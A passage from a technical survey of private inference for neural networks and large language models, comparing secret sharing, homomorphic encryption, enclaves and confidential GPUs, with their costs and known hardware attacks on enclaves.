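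Gazelle (2018) combined homomorphic encryption for the matrix products with another technique for ReLU. Delphi (2020) moved the encrypted steps to a preparation phase. The client can choose its shares at random before it has an input, so steps 1 to 3 can run in advance. During preparation, the client gets its part of the cancellation term without seeing the weights. The server then only has to do ordinary multiplication while the client waits. As with Slalom's masks, every query needs new preparation. *Hyena* (Roh and Choi, 2024) lists this as one of Delphi's main drawbacks.

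Packing thousands of numbers into one ciphertext also adds overhead, because adding numbers from different positions requires slow rotations. Cheetah (2022) arranges the numbers so that it needs no rotations, but it leaves parts of the ciphertexts unused, so it must send more of them. The weights also take up more space when stored in a form suited to encrypted multiplication. In Gazelle's format, VGG-16's weights take over 216 GB. Roh and Choi reduced weight storage by a factor of 2,000 to 8,000 with a different way of multiplying.

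These protocols don't hide the architecture. Both parties know how many layers there are, and their types and sizes.

### ReLU on a number that neither party knows

To apply ReLU, the parties must find out whether the shared value is negative without revealing it. Gazelle and Delphi do this with garbled circuits. One party writes the function as a circuit of logic gates and picks two random labels for each wire, one for 0 and one for 1. It then encrypts each gate's output labels so that the other party can decrypt only the one that matches the gate's inputs. *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (Cheerla, Ben Othmane and Morozov, 2025) also tested garbled circuits.

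The second party gets the labels for its own input bits through oblivious transfer. In this protocol, a sender offers several messages and the receiver learns exactly one of them, while the sender doesn't learn which one.

CrypTFlow2, by Rathee and colleagues, replaces the garbled circuits with a more efficient protocol built directly on oblivious transfer. Suppose the parties hold shares modulo 16, where 8 to 15 represent negative numbers. The shares 9 and 10, or 1001 and 1010 in binary, add up to 3. The sign of the sum depends on the two leading bits and on whether the remaining bits, here worth 1 and 2, produce a carry. Each party knows its own leading bit, so they only need to work out together whether $1 + 2 \ge 8$. This is true if one party's number, 2, is at least $8 - 1 = 7$, which only the other party knows.

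Comparing two private numbers is known as the millionaires' problem. Rathee and colleagues split both numbers into short blocks. For each block, one party prepares a masked answer for every value the other party's block could have, and the other party uses oblivious transfer to pick the one that matches its block. The two parties then combine the answers for neighbouring blocks in pairs until one answer is left. At each step, one number is smaller if its leading part is smaller, or if the leading parts are equal and the rest is smaller.

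Computing ReLU on a 32-bit number with this protocol takes 3,298 bits of communication and seven rounds of messages, compared with 32,256 bits and two rounds for a garbled circuit. Llama 3 8B computes 458,752 feed-forward activations per token. If these were ReLUs, they would require about 190 MB of communication with this protocol and 1.85 GB with garbled circuits. The model actually uses SiLU, which is harder to compute, and attention needs further communication. At the 25 MB per second that the SLIP paper assumes, even the 190 MB would take more than seven seconds.

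### Exact rounding and a gap in some proofs

After each product, the parties must divide the result by a power of two to restore the number of fractional bits. Some protocols have each party truncate its own share, which requires no communication but can make the result slightly wrong, and occasionally very wrong.

For a decimal example, suppose the parties work modulo 10,000 and want to divide the secret 127 by 10. The client's share is 4,356 and the server's is 5,771, which represents $-4{,}229$. Each party drops the last digit of its share, leaving 435 and $-422$, which add up to 13. If the client's share had been 4,359, the server's would have been $-4{,}232$ and the result 12. The error is much larger when the client's share is smaller than the secret. With shares of 50 and 77, for example, the server's share represents $-9{,}923$, and the result is $5 - 992 = -987$.

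The chance of the large error here is 127 in 10,000. With 32-bit shares and a typical product of about $2^{16}$, the chance is one in 65,536. In a layer with 4,096 such products, at least one would have this error in about 6% of runs.

Rathee and colleagues prove a formula for the exact quotient. The formula corrects the shortened shares with a few comparisons, which the parties compute with the protocol for the millionaires' problem. CrypTFlow2's output is therefore bit-for-bit identical to the integer model's. It uses about 54 times less communication than a garbled circuit to average 49 values.

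Shortening the shares locally also creates a problem for the security proof. In the example, the result is 13 only if the last digit of the client's share is between 0 and 6. An ideal protocol that rounded at random, independently of the shares, would not link the result to that digit. A simulator given only the result 13 can't determine which last digits are possible, so it can't reproduce the real record.

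This rounding leaks a little information about the secret. A client whose share ends in 5 and who learns that the result is 13 can conclude that the secret lies between 126 and 135, whereas independent random rounding would allow anything from 121 to 139. The client usually sees only new shares, not the result itself, but the result can still affect the final output. Exact rounding avoids the leak because its quotient depends only on the secret.

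### Running a whole language model on encrypted data

With fully homomorphic encryption, the client encrypts its prompt, the server runs the whole network on the encrypted numbers, and the client decrypts the answer. The two parties don't have to communicate at every layer, but the server has to do far more computation.

Most recent systems use a scheme called CKKS, which can only add, multiply and rotate encrypted vectors, so polynomials must replace all other functions. A ciphertext allows only a limited number of multiplications before it needs a slow refresh called bootstrapping. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) needed 5,890 bootstraps to process a prompt with Llama 3 8B. Its encoded weights would have taken up 112 TB, but compression that exploits repetition in the encoding reduced this to 982 GB.

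*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports running Llama 3 8B on a single GPU. It also compares its system with the one in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026), which encrypts only the end of a long prompt. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies the later stage, when the model writes its answer one token at a time. For the much smaller BERT-base, *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2.36 minutes per input on one GPU.

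| System | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, first token after a 128-token prompt | One B200 GPU | 241 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | The same | Eight B200 GPUs | 43 s |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, processing a 128-token prompt | One H100 GPU | 366 s |
| Park and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, prompt of 4,096 tokens with 128 encrypted | Eight RTX 4090 GPUs | 85 s |
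| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, each later token, 512 tokens of context | One A100 GPU | 5.2 min |

Without encryption, one B200 produces the first token in 0.02 seconds, about 12,000 times as fast as with encryption. Yu and colleagues estimated the encrypted time per token by adding up measurements of the individual parts. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take more than eight hours. Protocols with more interaction are also slow. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) lists 200 seconds for PUMA and 832 seconds for BumbleBee, both with LLaMA-7B.

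Encryption also changes which operations are slow. In ordinary inference the nonlinear functions take little computation, but they took more than 70% of the time per token in the encrypted system that Yu and colleagues improved on. One of these functions is softmax. Its exponentials suit CKKS, a scheme that handles thousands of values at once, but softmax also has to divide by a single sum that can vary widely. Yu and colleagues compute the division with TFHE, a scheme that looks up values in encrypted tables. Softmax over 1,024 scores took 22.2 seconds with both schemes, compared with 44.1 for CKKS alone and 57.9 for TFHE alone.

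Cheerla and colleagues measured a slowdown of more than 20,000 times for CKKS and 161 times for garbled circuits. Their network had only three inputs, so CKKS used three of the 8,192 positions in each ciphertext, and the comparison is weak evidence about large models.

None of the CKKS systems returns exactly the original model's output. In a short test without encryption, Fan and colleagues' polynomials alone raised perplexity from 12.67 to 12.79. In simulation, Yu and colleagues' approximations raised it by an average of 1.6% for Llama 3 8B and 3.3% for a model from DeepSeek.

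A polynomial approximation is accurate only within a chosen range and can be very wrong outside it. Fan and colleagues measured the usual range of each input and extended it by a factor of 1.2, but an unusual prompt could still produce values outside that range. The range also helps explain conflicting results for MOAI. Zhang and colleagues report that their method extends to Llama 3 8B, but when Yu and colleagues tested MOAI's nonlinear functions on that model, the results diverged because the attention scores fell outside the fixed range.

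### Handing encrypted weights to an untrusted machine

Fully homomorphic encryption hides the client's prompt from the server, but the server in these systems holds the weights unencrypted. Fan and colleagues even treat the weights as public. This suits a model owner who has a data centre and wants to protect customers' prompts, but not one who wants someone else's machine to run the model without learning the weights.

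To keep the weights unreadable to the untrusted machine, the owner would have to encrypt them before sending them. The machine would run the model on the encrypted weights and return an encrypted result for the owner to decrypt. The owner would do very little work, but the computation would be slower still, because almost every multiplication would involve two encrypted numbers instead of one. Cerium's compression also wouldn't work, because encrypted weights look random.

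CKKS would also be unsafe here without an extra precaution. It doesn't remove the error $e$ but treats it as part of the rounding error, so decryption returns $\Delta m + e$. The untrusted machine already has the pair $(c, d)$, because it computed the encrypted result. If the owner returns the decrypted numbers at full precision, the machine can calculate

$$d - (\Delta m + e) = c\cdot s \pmod q.$$

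This is a linear equation for the secret key, with no error term to make it hard to solve. In the schemes that these systems use, one ciphertext gives tens of thousands of such equations, so a few complete results could reveal the key and therefore every weight. Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio described this weakness of CKKS in 2021. The usual defence is to add more random noise to the result before releasing it, which makes the result less precise. In ordinary private inference the client has the key, so the leak matters only if the client shares its decrypted results.

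In an even simpler attack, a malicious machine sends the owner an encrypted weight in place of the model's output. Encrypted numbers all look random, so the owner can't tell the difference and decrypts the weight. Preventing this would require the machine to prove that it had computed the result correctly, which would add overhead to that of the encryption.

Another option is to divide the secret between two untrusted servers. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) gives each server one share of every hidden value, and both servers see the value under a one-time mask. Keys prepared in advance let each server apply a function to the masked value and obtain a share of the correct answer. The main experiments protect the input of a public model, but the method also works with secret-shared weights. It is 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as Sigma, an earlier system of the same kind. The two servers could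 recover everything by adding their shares together, so the owner needs two operators who won't collude.

### Program obfuscation

Ideally, an owner could turn the model into a program that runs without a trusted machine and reveals no more to a thief than black-box access would. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can do this for every program.

Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2020 that a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible under well-studied assumptions. It guarantees only that nobody can tell which of two equally long programs with identical behaviour was obfuscated. That doesn't directly imply that the weights are hidden, and the known constructions are far too slow to run a neural network.

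### Combining an enclave with encryption

Much of the computation in encrypted inference comes from nonlinear functions and bootstrapping. An enclave that holds the key can do both more easily by decrypting the numbers, computing on them normally and encrypting them again. *Bifrost* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a processor enclave in this way for the nonlinear steps and part of attention, while the GPU multiplies encrypted activations by the weight matrices. In a faster version, the enclave processes the whole prompt and uses the GPU only to generate the answer.

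That version reduced the time to the first token by a factor of 15 to 53 on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For Llama 3 8B, Chen and colleagues estimate that Bifrost would be about ten times as fast as an earlier encrypted system, but they did not measure this.

Bifrost divides the work much as Slalom does, but with encryption in place of masks. The enclave doesn't have to prepare a cancellation term for each message, but the GPU has to compute on ciphertexts instead of ordinary field elements. An owner who already trusts an enclave can keep the messages just as secret with masks, and the GPU then runs at close to its normal speed.

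### GPUs that protect the whole model

Recent data-centre GPUs have their own secure mode, so the owner can run the entire model on a GPU without splitting it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works with an Intel processor:

1. The processor runs the owner's software in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host's operating system can't read or change.
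2. The GPU starts in its secure mode and encrypts its connections to the processor and to other GPUs.
3. The processor and the GPU each produce a signed attestation report. The GPU releases its session keys only after these reports have passed verification.
4. The owner sends the weights, which stay protected in memory and on every connection while the model runs.

The GPU does the same floating-point arithmetic as usual, so the owner doesn't have to round weights to integers or replace any functions. Most of the extra time is spent encrypting data that moves between the processor and the GPU. PipeLLM predicts which data the GPU will need next and encrypts it ahead of time. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), this brings throughput close to that of an unprotected system for models with up to 175 billion parameters. For phones, the same review describes TZ-LLM, which stores the weights encrypted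 and decrypts each layer inside an enclave just before using it.

These systems have no security proof comparable to SLIP's. The owner has to trust the manufacturers, their firmware and the isolation of the hardware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) points out that the confidential virtual machine can fully configure the GPU, so a flaw in the processor's defences can also expose the GPU.

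Physical access is the main limit. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of confidential virtual machines, explains that the design assumes whoever houses the computer won't tamper with the chips or the memory connections. Users therefore don't have to trust a data-centre company to run the software, but they do have to trust it with the hardware. The same assumption can't be made about someone who steals a laptop.

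### How attackers have broken enclaves

Two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, rely on physical access. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both use an interposer, a small device that the attacker plugs in between a memory module and its slot. They exploit the deterministic memory encryption of current server enclaves, which produces identical ciphertext when a program writes the same data to the same address twice. Correcting this requires new hardware.

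In the TEE.fail attack, the attacker records encrypted data on its way to memory and infers secrets from repetitions in it. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), attackers used it to extract the key that certifies attestation reports on Intel TDX. Battering RAM makes several memory addresses refer to the same physical location, so the attacker can reach protected data through an unprotected address. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) also cites WireTap, an attack on SGX on servers through the memory connection, and Heracles, an attack on AMD's confidential virtual machines.

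These attacks violate the assumption that the attacker can't see inside the trusted party. In a hybrid protocol, the trusted party's memory contains the secret weights, the masks and the check vectors. Suppose the attacker sees the message $(94, 56)$ and reads the mask $(90, 50)$ from the enclave. Subtracting the mask from the message gives the activations $(4, 6)$. The messages are as random as before, but the simulator's record contains no masks, so it no longer matches what the attacker sees. If the attacker can also restore old memory contents, the enclave might use the same mask twice.

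If an attacker steals an attestation key, the earlier premise that the owner gave the secret part to a genuine trusted party no longer holds. The attacker can sign a report for a fake enclave, and the owner then sends the secret weights to that enclave. Stealing the key doesn't always require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The attackers first ran their own code on the security processor inside the chip, then read out the secret seed from which it derives its attestation keys. The same danger applies to a confidential GPU, because the owner relies on the processor's report as well as the GPU's.

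Side-channel attacks break a third assumption, that the attacker sees only the protocol's messages. TDXploit, which *Proof of Cloud* also cites, interrupts a program on Intel TDX after single instructions and observes how it uses the processor's cache. This would be especially harmful to an enclave that uses sparse masks based on LPN, because the attacker could see which columns of the precomputed matrix the enclave reads.

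All these attacks target enclaves on machines that the attacker can reach. If SLIP's trusted party is an ordinary server in the owner's building, an interposer in the customer's laptop captures only the exposed weights and masked messages. *TEE Anchor* notes that a well-guarded data centre also protects well against interposers. A remote trusted party is therefore safer, but each exchange of messages takes much longer.

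| Approach | What it hides | What it depends on | Exactness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIP with fresh uniform masks in every layer | Secret part of the weights | A safe partition and a secure trusted party | Equal to the integer model | Trusted party does 102% of each layer's multiplications, mostly in advance |
| SLIP with masks from dual LPN | Secret part of the weights | The same, and the hardness of LPN | Equal to the integer model | About 6% of the multiplications plus mask generation, and 120 GB of storage |
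| Two-party inference with CrypTFlow2 | Weights from the client, input from the server | Two parties that follow the protocol, and standard cryptography | Equal to the integer model | At least 190 MB of communication per token for an 8B model |
| Homomorphic encryption with CKKS | Input from the server | A server that follows the protocol, and the hardness of learning with errors | Approximate | 43 s for the first token on eight GPUs, about 5 min for each later token on one |
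| Two servers with shared weights | Weights and input from each server | Servers that don't collude | Depends on how the protocol approximates functions | Constant communication and new keys for every query |
| Confidential GPU | Weights and input from the operator's software | Sound hardware and no physical attack | Equal to the floating-point model on the same GPU | Close to normal speed |
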